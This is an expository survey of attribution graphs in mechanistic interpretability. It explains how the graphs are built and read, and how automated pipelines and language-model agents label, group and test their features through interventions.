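# Language-model agents as readers and summarizers of attribution graphs

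## What is an attribution graph, and how does a person read one?

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps by which a language model produced one particular output. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A language model's procedures emerge in training, as billions of numerical weights adjust to predict text better, and a person can learn almost nothing about them from the weights alone. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced the graphs in their present form in two companion papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024.

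A computer can build an attribution graph in seconds or minutes, but a trained person may need an hour or two to understand it. This is the main reason researchers have begun using other language models to read the graphs.

### Tokens, layers and features

A language model takes in text as tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It processes the text through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information from one token's position to another. MLPs process the information at each position separately, using many small units called neurons. Each position has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which attention heads and MLPs read from and add their results to. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the last position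 into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each one responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for features instead of studying individual neurons. A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to stand for one recognisable thing, such as "Texas".

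One way to find features is to train a transcoder, a second network that imitates one of the model's MLP layers. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), the transcoder takes the MLP layer's input h, computes a long list of feature activations, z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), and reconstructs the layer's output as W_dec z + b_dec. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises having many active features. The transcoders Hanna and Ameisen used for the Qwen-3 family of open models have 163,840 features per layer, nearly all of which are zero on any given token. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the stream when active.

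Ameisen and colleagues used a variant, the cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to every later MLP layer as well as their own. This shortens the graphs. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from ordinary per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. But the original model may pass the concept along layer by layer, in which case the shorter graph is less faithful.

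### Building the graph

Replacing all of a model's MLP layers with transcoders yields a replacement model that only roughly matches the original. With the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model, the replacement picked the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. To study a single prompt, they added back the difference between the MLP layer's true output and the transcoder's output at every layer and position. They also froze the attention patterns (the weights that determine which earlier tokens each head draws on) and some scaling factors at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only on that prompt.

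Freezing those parts also makes the mathematics simple. The input to each feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network, so each contribution has an exact size. The graph has four kinds of node: the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes (the differences that the researchers added back) and the likeliest output tokens. An edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

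weight(s → t) = a(s) × g(s → t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and g(s → t) is a gradient, the amount by which the target's input rises for each unit of the source, with the frozen parts held fixed. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has activation 5 and each unit of it adds 0.4 to the input of a "Texas" feature. The edge between them then has weight 2.

The raw graph is too large to read. About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, counting indirect paths as well as direct ones. The procedure first rescales the edges into each node so that their absolute values add up to 1. A path's strength is the product of its rescaled edges, and if A is the matrix of those edges, the sum A + A² + A³ + … gives the total strength of all paths between any two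 nodes. The software then keeps the smallest set of nodes that accounts for a chosen share of the influence on the output, typically 80%, and does the same for edges at around 98%.

The threshold affects what a reader sees. On one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues got 27 nodes at a threshold of 0.7, 55 at the default of 0.8, and 236 at 0.95. The completeness scores, which measure how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for, were 0.58, 0.70 and 0.87 respectively.

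An attribution graph's nodes can also be the model's MLP neurons. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) build graphs from the neurons whose attribution to the output exceeds a threshold. How much this loses compared with transcoder features is an open question. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder clearly beat neurons on all their measures. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), whose subtitle calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise", reports a more mixed result. It compares neurons and transcoders by replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders, another common type, did not.

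### Reading the Dallas graph

In the standard teaching example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have seen so many similar sentences in training that "Dallas" and "capital" together trigger "Austin", and the answer alone doesn't show which.

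The reader opens the graph in an interactive viewer. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library, provides one, and the public website Neuronpedia offers the same kind of graph for Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. Clicking on a node shows the nodes that contribute most to it and the nodes it contributes most to.

People often read an attribution graph backward from the output. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) note this in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* when discussing what their own automatic annotation lacks. In the Dallas graph, the reader starts at "Austin" and looks at what feeds into it. Some edges come from features that push the model towards the word "Austin", others from features that push it towards capital cities in general, and others from features related to Texas.

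Those descriptions are labels the reader has to supply. For each feature, the viewer shows the passages from a large body of text that activated it most, and the output tokens it most strongly promotes or suppresses. The easiest features to label are those in early layers, which respond to particular words, and those in late layers, which promote particular words. The ones in the middle are more abstract, and reading example passages can mislead. In a study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues labeled a feature "a sum ending in 5" because of what followed it in the examples, when it actually represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They caught such errors only because arithmetic let them check a feature against every possible input.

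Next the reader groups features that do the same job on this prompt into supernodes. One of the Texas features in Haiku responds to text about law and government in Texas, but the legal part doesn't matter for this prompt, so the reader groups it with the other Texas features. In the annotated Gemma graph that Hanna and colleagues link to, the "Texas" supernode holds six features, all at the token "Dallas", in layers 4 to 20. The "capital" supernode holds five, at the token "capital". The reader has to judge which similarities matter. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, but no method they tried covered all the groupings they needed.

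The reader can propose a mechanism from perhaps half a dozen supernodes and the arrows between them. For Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues concluded that "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, that "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and that the "Texas" and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features. They also found edges directly from "Dallas" to "Austin" features, so the model has a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

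An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so researchers test whether the original model works the same way by intervening on it. They change a feature's activation, multiply the change by the feature's decoder vector, and add the result to the MLP output during a run of the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in Haiku, the "Texas" features weakened while "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it give completions that were not capitals. The researchers then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and used the California features from that run to replace the Texas features in the Dallas run. The model answered "Sacramento".

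Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap on Gemma-2 2B. When they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value, the probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087 and that of "Sacramento" rose to 0.303. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, reports that interrupting the Texas step in Neuronpedia's viewer changed the output to "Albany", and that interrupting the capital step changed it to "Texas". Lin calls this strong evidence but does not call it proof.

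That caution seems right, because the experimenters choose the strength of the intervention and the range of layers. Ameisen and colleagues say that they usually sweep over the layers and report the setting with the largest effect. They also tend to perturb whole supernodes and check only the direction of the change. The technique used on Haiku also guarantees that effects on features before the intervention layer match the graph's direct edges, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's output. They also fixed their labels and groupings before measuring any intervention, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

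### How long a reading takes

According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes, and "the overall picture is usually clear within 1–2 hours". Testing by intervention takes longer. Patel and colleagues cite the 1–2 hour figure as the time a researcher needs to annotate a graph fully. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, estimates that an experienced circuit tracer needs about two hours per prompt.

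These are experts' impressions of their own pace, not results from timed studies. The figure from Lindsey and colleagues also covers only the cases where the method works, and they report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Beginners are much slower. A forum post about the project, also titled *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, describes spending several days annotating printed activations from the Dallas graph by hand.

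Computing a graph, by contrast, took Hanna and Ameisen from a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model to a minute or two for one with 14 billion parameters. By August 2025, Neuronpedia's users had generated more than 7,000 graphs. Reading 7,000 graphs at one to two hours each would take 7,000 to 14,000 hours.

### What the graph leaves out

Error nodes mark the places where the transcoder failed to reproduce the model. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them, so a reader who traces a path back to an error node has to stop there. The largest Haiku transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. In one example, Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled capitals and spelling, for password-stealing software. Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the origin of the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

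Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph also doesn't show why attention heads drew on a particular token, only what information they carried from it to another token. For example, if a multiple-choice question asks what year the Second World War ended and 1945 is option B, the graph for the answer "B" leads back to a feature that is active on the correct option but doesn't show how the model picked out 1945. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) mentions an extension that covers attention, though at that time nobody had reproduced it on open models.

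Ordinary attribution graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the output. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and familiar names suppress them. To understand why the model answered a question about a famous person, a reader has to know that these features would otherwise have been active, but the graph doesn't show them.

A graph also covers only one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare it to an execution trace, the log of a single run of a program. It can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. The replacement model may also reach its results differently from the original. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both models in the same way, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

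### Component circuits and other tools

Much of the evidence on automated circuit reading concerns an older kind of object, the component circuit, which is a set of attention heads and MLP layers that together carry out a task across many prompts. A well-known one in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, handles sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists it as 18 attention heads in six groups, each with its own function.

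An attribution graph for the same sentence would consist only of features active on that sentence, with the attention heads hidden inside the edges. A component circuit is made up of the heads themselves, and explaining it means working out what each head does across the whole family of sentences. Heads are coarse units, since one head may play unrelated roles in other kinds of text, but explaining a component circuit often depends on knowing why a head attended where it did, which attribution graphs don't explain. A person or system that explains component circuits well may therefore be poor at reading attribution graphs, and vice versa.

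Two standard tools for studying component circuits are the logit lens and activation patching. The logit lens converts the residual stream part-way through the model directly into next-token probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. On the Dallas prompt, it might show the layer at which "Austin" first becomes likely. Activation patching replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another. For example, a researcher could move one head's output from the Oakland prompt into the Dallas run. If the answer shifts towards "Sacramento", that head carries some of the relevant information.

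Steering is a freer kind of intervention, in which the researcher scales a feature by a chosen amount, or adds a chosen amount of a direction to the residual stream, often while the model is generating text. Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma-2 2B the start of a Spanish sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays. The model normally continued in Spanish, but when they held the features for Spanish at −2 times their original value, it continued in English, about the Boston Celtics.

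### Labelling by machine

Automatic labelling began with single units. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues used a language model to describe individual neurons from the text that activated them, and Neuronpedia now displays machine-written labels of this kind beside its features. In such a fixed pipeline, people decide which data to collect and the language model only interprets them. An agent is a language model that also chooses the experiments. It works in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to try next, until it writes a conclusion. When Ameisen and colleagues read their graphs in 2025, they sometimes started from machine-written labels, but they generally found human labels more reliable.

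## Can a language model label and group a graph's parts in a fixed pipeline?

Three systems published in 2025 and 2026 use a fixed pipeline to sort an attribution graph's nodes into supernodes and name them.

The systems differ mainly in the evidence they use to group nodes. *ADAG*, released in April 2026, compares what drives each node and which answers the node promotes. Patel and colleagues have a language model write a description of each node and then sort the descriptions. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, run the model on a few new prompts and compare how each node responds. ADAG's graphs consist mainly of MLP neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. The other two systems read graphs of transcoder features from Gemma-2 2B.

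### Grouping by causes and effects

People usually label a feature from the passages that activate it and the tokens it promotes, but these describe the feature only at the position where it is active. To test how much this misses, ADAG's developers, at Stanford and the research organisation Transluce, took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama and traced what drove each one on the 20 passages that activated it most. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers. Neurons can also affect predictions at later positions. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position in the text.

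ADAG therefore gives each neuron an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers for each prompt. The input attribution has one entry for every token of the prompt:

Attr_i = x_i × ∂m/∂x_i

Here m is the neuron's activation, x_i is the model's representation of token i, and the derivative is the rate at which the activation changes with that representation. The output contribution has one entry for each of the likeliest next tokens, five by default:

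Contrib_j = m × ∂y_j/∂m

where y_j is the logit of candidate j. On the Dallas prompt, a neuron's first list might put nearly all its weight on "Dallas", and its second might have a large positive number for "Austin" and a negative one for "Oklahoma".

The pipeline then compares every pair of neurons. On each prompt it computes the cosine similarity between their input lists, A, and between their output lists, C. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists have the same pattern, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. ADAG sets negative values to 0 and combines the two numbers with a harmonic mean:

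similarity = 2AC / (A + C)

The harmonic mean stays low unless both numbers are high. With A = 0.9 and C = 0.1 it is 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5. If two neurons both respond to "Dallas" but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, C is negative and the similarity is 0. This is useful because the neurons' opposite effects would partly cancel out if a researcher amplified them as a group. ADAG averages the similarity over all the prompts on which both neurons appear in the graph.

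Spectral clustering uses the table of similarities, S, to group the neurons. It computes the matrix I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix and D holds each neuron's total similarity to all the others. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give each neuron a short list of coordinates, which place strongly linked neurons close together. The k-means algorithm then divides these points into k clusters. The developers chose k by hand, using 64 for a set of questions about state capitals. With 64 clusters, almost no pairs of neurons in the same cluster had wholly opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% of pairs when the developers ran k-means directly on the profiles.

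ADAG first uses language models at this step. An explainer model receives the prompts, with the tokens that most strongly drive a cluster highlighted, and describes what activates the cluster. For the output side, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, receives the candidate next tokens with scores from −10 to 10 and describes what the cluster promotes or suppresses. A simulator, another language model, then receives the description and the same prompts without the scores, and predicts the scores. Each description's grade is the correlation between the predicted and true scores, where 1 is perfect. Bills and colleagues devised this scoring method for single neurons. ADAG samples several descriptions per cluster and keeps the one with the highest grade. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, condenses the input and output descriptions into a label of one to three words.

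### Grouping by written description

Patel and colleagues looked for the simplest method that would give useful results. In their method, GPT-5 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, does every step without mathematical clustering and costs less than a dollar per graph.

The language model first describes each feature, using five passages that activate the feature and the tokens it promotes and suppresses. Its instructions are to distinguish features that represent a thing from features that signal that the thing is about to appear. For example, a feature that is active on the word "Dallas" gets the label "Dallas". A feature that is active on small words such as "in" and "the" before place names, and promotes "Washington" and "Beijing", gets the label "say capital city".

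Grouping then takes three passes. In the first, the model receives descriptions of the 50 features that most influence the output, then proposes and names supernodes. In the second, it receives the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigns each one to an existing supernode, to a new one in rare cases, or to none. The final pass merges duplicate groups, moves misplaced features and drops groups unrelated to the prompt. It also collects features for irrelevant senses of a word, so that "capital" in the financial sense isn't grouped with capital cities. Features for grammar and punctuation mostly stay ungrouped.

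At every pass, the language model also receives the original prompt and the studied model's three most likely next tokens. This information helps it judge which distinctions matter but complicates one of the tests below.

### Grouping by response to test prompts

Birardi and Paulo give the language model the much smaller job of writing test prompts. It picks out concepts from the Dallas prompt, such as Dallas, Texas and capital. It then writes four or five short sentences, called probes, that keep a similar pattern but vary the content, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The software measures every feature's activation on every probe, then uses fixed rules to label and group the features.

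One feature in layer 20 shows why a single prompt isn't enough to choose a label. On the Dallas prompt it peaks on "is", so it could be a detector for that word. On the probes it peaks on "is", "the" and "as", and its highest activation comes on the "the" just before "capital city". The word "capital" comes next at each of these positions, so the rules name the feature "Say (capital)".

The rules sort features into four roles. A feature that peaks on the same content word across the probes is a detector for that word. A feature from layer 7 or later that peaks on small grammatical words is a "Say X" feature, and the software takes the nearest content word within seven tokens as X. A feature that is active across most of a sentence without a sharp peak marks a relationship. Most of the others are concept features, which respond to a family of related words. Features with the same role and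 the same name form a supernode.

A researcher can trace each of these decisions to a particular threshold and change it, which isn't possible with a language model's judgement about where a feature belongs. Birardi and Paulo tuned the thresholds by hand on pilot graphs. When they changed each of the four main ones by 10%, at most 1.5% of features changed role. But automatic clustering of the same measurements favoured about ten groups over four, so the roles are coarse. The rules also rely on a list of 87 English grammatical words. For a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit", the groups made no sense until the researchers added French words to the list.

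### How the groups and labels scored

*ADAG* compares machine and human descriptions of eight supernodes that researchers had picked by hand from Llama's Dallas circuit in an earlier study. An expert wrote descriptions from the same information that the explainer model received, and the simulator graded both sets. For what activates a supernode, the model's descriptions had a mean correlation of 0.774 and the expert's 0.779. For what a supernode promotes, the model's mean was 0.812 and the expert's 0.648. Scores for individual supernodes sometimes differed widely. For what activates the "say Austin" group, for example, the expert scored 0.665 and the model 0.437.

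The comparison favoured the model in one respect, because its scores are for the best of 20 descriptions, chosen by the same simulator that graded them. The developers found that going from 5 samples to 20 raised the scores substantially, so a person who wrote 20 descriptions and submitted the best would probably improve too. With one expert and eight supernodes from a single circuit, the result supports rough parity on inputs but is weak evidence of how large the model's lead on outputs would be elsewhere.

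Patel and colleagues compared groupings instead of descriptions. They used 15 graphs of Gemma-2 2B that Hanna and colleagues had annotated by hand, on prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". For every supernode, whether made by a person or the pipeline, a language model wrote a new description from its members. GPT-5 mini then served as the judge in two tests. In feature detection, it received the supernode's description and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the one feature that belonged to the supernode. In text detection, it received ten passages and had to pick the five that activated members of the supernode.

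When the pipeline grouped only the 50 most influential features, it scored 80.8% on feature detection, against 66.6% for the human groupings and 22.1% for random ones. Its supernodes had about four features each, close to the human average of about five. On text detection, the pipeline scored 81.7% and the human groupings scored 81.8%. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and all features included, the human groupings did slightly better on text detection, scoring 72.0% against the pipeline's 70.9%.

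The gap on feature detection probably exists because the pipeline groups features with similar descriptions, and the test measures that similarity. People also group features by the job they do on a particular prompt, even when their descriptions differ, which earns no credit on this test. The gap vanishes on the text test, which depends less on the descriptions of individual features.

Birardi and Paulo scored the groups by how much of the graph they covered. On the Dallas prompt, their supernodes had a replacement score of 0.53 and a completeness score of 0.83, compared with 0.30 and 0.70 for a human-annotated version of the graph on Neuronpedia. But the pipeline grouped 458 features and the human annotator only 21. Both scores count ungrouped features as unexplained, so they tend to rise as the groups take in more of the graph, and neither depends on whether the labels are correct.

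### What a recognisable label proves

Patel and colleagues used arithmetic to check whether high scores meant that the pipeline had found a mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues had already shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two parallel paths, one that gets the last digit exactly and one that estimates the size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition prompts in Gemma and had a language model classify the names of the resulting 1,885 supernodes. About 65% of the names referred to surface tokens, such as a particular digit or the plus sign, and 29% referred to the output of a number. Only 12 referred to anything that could count as an arithmetic mechanism.

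Those groups still scored well on 20 of the arithmetic graphs, with 87% for feature detection and 70% for text detection. A judge could easily tell which features belonged under "digit 4", although nothing in the labels explained how the model adds. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure.

Simulator scores measure how well a reader who has the description can predict a cluster's numbers on a given set of prompts. A claim about a mechanism also implies that one group drives another and that the model would answer differently without it, and the simulator doesn't test either of these.

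The description with the highest correlation can also contain nonsense. In *ADAG*'s full list for the capitals questions, the description of what activates the Dallas cluster mentions "hard drinks" and "Virginia Beach" alongside "Dallas". The description for a Florida cluster mentions Tucson, Cedar and Birmingham, and one for North Carolina starts with the meaningless string "mustacheardownloader". The short labels at the end of the pipeline look much tidier, but they aren't stable. Cluster 36 is labeled "Los Angeles California" in the intervention results and "state tokens" in the list of descriptions. A person who reads only the finished graph would see none of these problems.

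The best evidence that a description-based pipeline can recover a real step comes from Patel and colleagues, who tested theirs on 100 two-hop prompts. Half asked for the capital of the state containing a given city, and half for the capital of the country. The pipeline produced a supernode for the unstated state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the graph contained the relevant features but the pipeline did not group them. In the third, the pruned graph had no such features.

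This is a stricter test than recognising a label, because the right answer was fixed in advance. It is still imperfect, because the language model that named the groups was given the prompt and the likely answers, and any competent model can infer "Texas" from "Dallas" and "Austin" alone. The instructions do require names to come from the feature descriptions. The pipeline did not invent a group for the one graph without intermediate features, which is reassuring, but a single case can't show how often it would. A better test would include many prompts that the model being studied answers without the middle step.

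### Testing the groups by intervention

Interventions give more direct evidence about the mechanism. The probability of the correct answer fell when Patel and colleagues set the features in the middle-step supernodes to zero, and rose when they doubled them. *ADAG* set each cluster to zero in turn on the Dallas question, which Llama normally answered with "Austin" at 96.5%. Removing the "Dallas Texas" cluster reduced this to 52.7%, with "Oklahoma" at 22.1% and "Atlanta" at 11.8%. Removing a cluster labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" at 93.4%, as if it had found the state but not gone on to the capital. Most other clusters had little effect. *ADAG* also found that steering clusters changed how often Llama gave harmful medical advice.

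The Dallas result fits the two-step account, but the matching test for California is weaker. On the question whose answer is Sacramento, removing the "Los Angeles California" cluster left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, while removing most other clusters left it at roughly 93% to 94%. The arithmetic results are even harder to interpret. ADAG's addition clusters have more specific labels than Patel and colleagues got, though the one labeled "sums near 42" responds to sums around both 40 and 140. On 18 + 24, neither removing nor doubling any single cluster changed the top answer from 42. Llama may add by combining many rough rules, none of them essential, or the clusters may divide up the computation in the wrong places. Changing one cluster at a time can't distinguish between these explanations.

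If intervening on a labelled group makes the model lose the correct answer, that is also weak evidence for the label, as Birardi and Paulo found when they ran controls. They tested groups by trying to swap one answer for another. For example, they suppressed the groups from a prompt about Fort Wayne, Indiana, and amplified the groups from one about a city in Minnesota, to see whether the model would answer "Saint Paul". For comparison, they intervened on the same number of random features in each layer, chosen from outside the named groups. On state capitals, the random features removed the original answer in 83.4% of cases, almost as often as the labelled groups, at 92.8%. In the other three sets of prompts, the random features removed it more often than the labelled groups. An imprecise intervention can make the model lose an answer, but steering it to a particular new one requires features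 that carry that answer.

On that harder test, the labelled groups did far better than either control. The table shows the share of pairs where the model switched to the new answer. The last column shows the results of intervening on the most influential features in the graph, with total influence matched to that of the labelled groups.

| Prompts | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
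|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

For the painters, the last control covered only 56 of the pairs, too few to separate the labelled groups from the influential features.

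These are best-case figures. For each pair, the software tried seven combinations of groups (the city alone, the state and the capital together, and so on), then searched over strengths, and counted the pair as a success if any attempt worked. When it used all the labelled groups at one standard strength, it succeeded on 31.4% of the state pairs and 6.7% of the book pairs. The random controls got three draws and the same search over strengths, but not the seven combinations. The definition of success was also loose. In one pair of paintings, the software counted a swap to Monet as a success although the probability of "Claude" never rose above about 6% and "Georges", for Seurat, remained much more likely.

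A smaller experiment suggests that the extra attempts don't explain the whole effect. Birardi and Paulo fixed Texas as the target, because the Dallas graph was the only one with a human annotation, and used each of the other 49 states as a starting point. The pipeline's groups moved the answer to "Austin" for 40 states, and the human annotator's groups did so for 38. When the researchers shuffled the labels on the annotator's features and allowed the same seven combinations, the answer moved to "Austin" for no states. The pipeline matched the annotator's results on this prompt without finding the annotator's short list of features that mattered. It amplified an average of 97 features per attempt, compared with four for the annotator's groups.

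The failures show that a label can identify a group's topic correctly but misdescribe its role in the computation. The researchers tried to turn a question about who founded the maker of Windows into one about Oculus by amplifying the "company" groups from the Oculus prompt. The model output "Rift", an Oculus product, instead of the founder's name. Birardi and Paulo suggest that these features encode the product's identity. Amplifying the groups for Kansas produced "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. Someone checking either label against example passages would probably have accepted it.

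### What the pipelines ignore

Patel and colleagues point out that their method groups features without considering their layer, their token position, or the strength of the connections between them, although the finished graph still shows the connections. A "Texas" feature at the word "Dallas" and another at the end of the sentence could end up in the same supernode even if the first activates the second, which would hide that step of the computation.

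*ADAG* uses more of the graph's structure, because its profiles link each neuron to the prompt and to the answer, but they don't record which other neurons lie in between. All three systems also use graphs built with attention frozen. Birardi and Paulo think this may explain some of their failed swaps, since they let attention change during the interventions.

The choice of unit also affects how much a pipeline can group. Patel and colleagues' pipeline grouped 21.6% of Gemma's MLP neurons, compared with 60.2% of transcoder features. For a question about Burlington, the transcoder version had a group for Vermont but the neuron version didn't. Patel and colleagues take the lower share for neurons as a sign that many of them don't represent any clean concept. ADAG's results suggest that passages that activate a neuron may instead be poor evidence of what it does. Nobody has yet compared such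 passages with ADAG's kind of evidence on the same neurons.

The range of prompts is narrow. Birardi and Paulo tested only two-step factual questions in one small model, and they don't claim to have found the full mechanism behind any of them. Patel and colleagues studied one small model and used one language model as the annotator. ADAG's developers repeated their capitals experiment on Qwen3 32B, a larger open model, where removing one cluster for Austin and Dallas cut "Austin" from nearly 100% to 2.6%.

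A fixed pipeline also cannot follow up on a doubtful label. If a group called "Kansas" might really represent "cities in Kansas", a person would write and run a prompt that distinguishes the two readings. Birardi and Paulo's probes are the same for every feature, and they mostly restate the original prompt rather than test whether a label is wrong. The researchers propose adding near-miss probes and letting an agent with a limited budget choose each one based on the previous result.

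## What tools do agents use to query features, graphs and interventions?

An agent's tools determine what evidence it sees and which experiments it can run to follow up on a doubtful label.

*Context Compaction Theory*, a 2026 paper on agents in general, describes how tool calls work. A surrounding program gives the language model a list of tools, with each one's name, parameters and purpose. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request instead of ordinary text. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input, called its context. A long result therefore leaves less room for other information the agent needs.

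Only one of the agents described below, Circuit Oracle, reads attribution graphs. Most of the others explain single features, or the attention heads and MLP layers of a component circuit. One runs many kinds of experiment on AI models, and another evaluates interpretability research. The designers of all these agents had to choose which tools an agent could call and how much output the tools would return.

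### A menu of four tools

Haklay and colleagues gave their agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, a fixed set of tools. The agent explains one attention head or MLP layer at a time, in component circuits that earlier researchers had located in GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models.

| Tool | What the agent supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Token positions | Prompts | The tokens of each prompt, numbered |
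| Attention patterns | Prompts, a position in each, a list of heads | How strongly each head attends from that position to other tokens |
| Logit lens | Prompts, a position in each, a list of components | The tokens that each component's output most promotes, 20 by default |
| Activation patching | Pairs of prompts, a position in each, a list of components | The change in next-token probabilities after swapping in a component's output from the other prompt |

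The agent starts with 20 prompts from the task, plus attention and logit-lens results for ten of them. In each round it analyses the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses, requests experiments, and states the purpose of each. It averaged 14.2 calls over 4.5 rounds per component. Its instructions require patching because attention patterns and the logit lens show what a component does but not whether the answer depends on it.

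In one run, the agent studied an attention head in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink. In the initial results, the head attended mainly to the person who wasn't giving, with a weight of 0.81 on "Joseph" when Gregory was the giver. The agent considered whether the head responds only to giving, finds the other person whatever the verb, or attends to names in certain positions. It then wrote sentences with "talked to" and "listened to", swapped the order of the names, and tried three people instead of two. It concluded that the head promotes the name of the person who isn't acting, and that this works for people but not companies.

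Calls like these are short, and a person can follow the reasoning from one to the next. But the agent has no tool for querying features, and the patching tool reports the effect of each component separately. If either of two heads can compensate for the other, patching them one at a time may show little effect for both. The agent also never compares components directly. A later step groups its finished descriptions without running new experiments.

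The tool descriptions also include advice on interpretation. For example, if patching lowers the probability of the correct token, the agent should conclude that the patched component helped produce it. Such rules keep the agent's interpretations consistent, but a flaw in a rule affects every explanation that relies on it.

### Writing code

An agent that writes its own code isn't limited to a fixed set of tools. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) describe one such agent, HyVE ("Hypothesize, Validate, Explain"), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* They tested it mainly on 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out known algorithms. Given the location of a circuit, HyVE explains its components one at a time.

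HyVE has three tools. Two of them list and read files, so that the agent can look up the helper functions its developers wrote for common experiments. The third runs Python code. For each component, the agent goes through three stages:

1. **Observe.** It writes a plan, then code that records what the component does. Interventions aren't allowed yet.
2. **Hypothesize.** It proposes a role for the component that fits the observation and avoids any hypothesis it has already refuted.
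3. **Validate.** It writes a second plan, including the result it expects if the hypothesis is right, and then code with at least one intervention. It must decide whether the evidence supports or refutes the hypothesis, and its instructions favour refuting when the result is ambiguous.

If a hypothesis is refuted, the agent returns to the second stage. The agent gets up to three rounds per component, and up to five attempts at running code in each observation or validation stage. If no hypothesis survives, HyVE keeps the latest one as a tentative explanation.

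In one of the test models, the output at each position is the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". HyVE observed that the first MLP layer's output for "x" was about 2.65 units away from its output for other tokens, while its outputs for the other tokens were within 0.07 of each other. It proposed that the layer detects "x", then swapped the layer's outputs for "x" and "c". The model behaved almost exactly as if the token had changed. The normalised effect was 0.97 in one direction and 0.99 in the other, where 1 would be a complete switch.

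Agents can run almost any experiment by writing code, but they can make mistakes in the code. The share of code runs that finished without an error ranged from 52% with GPT-5.4 to 93% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Common mistakes included giving arrays the wrong shape, misusing library functions, and miscounting positions because of the extra marker at the start of each sequence. Each run starts in a fresh process with the studied model already loaded, so the code can't use anything an earlier run computed.

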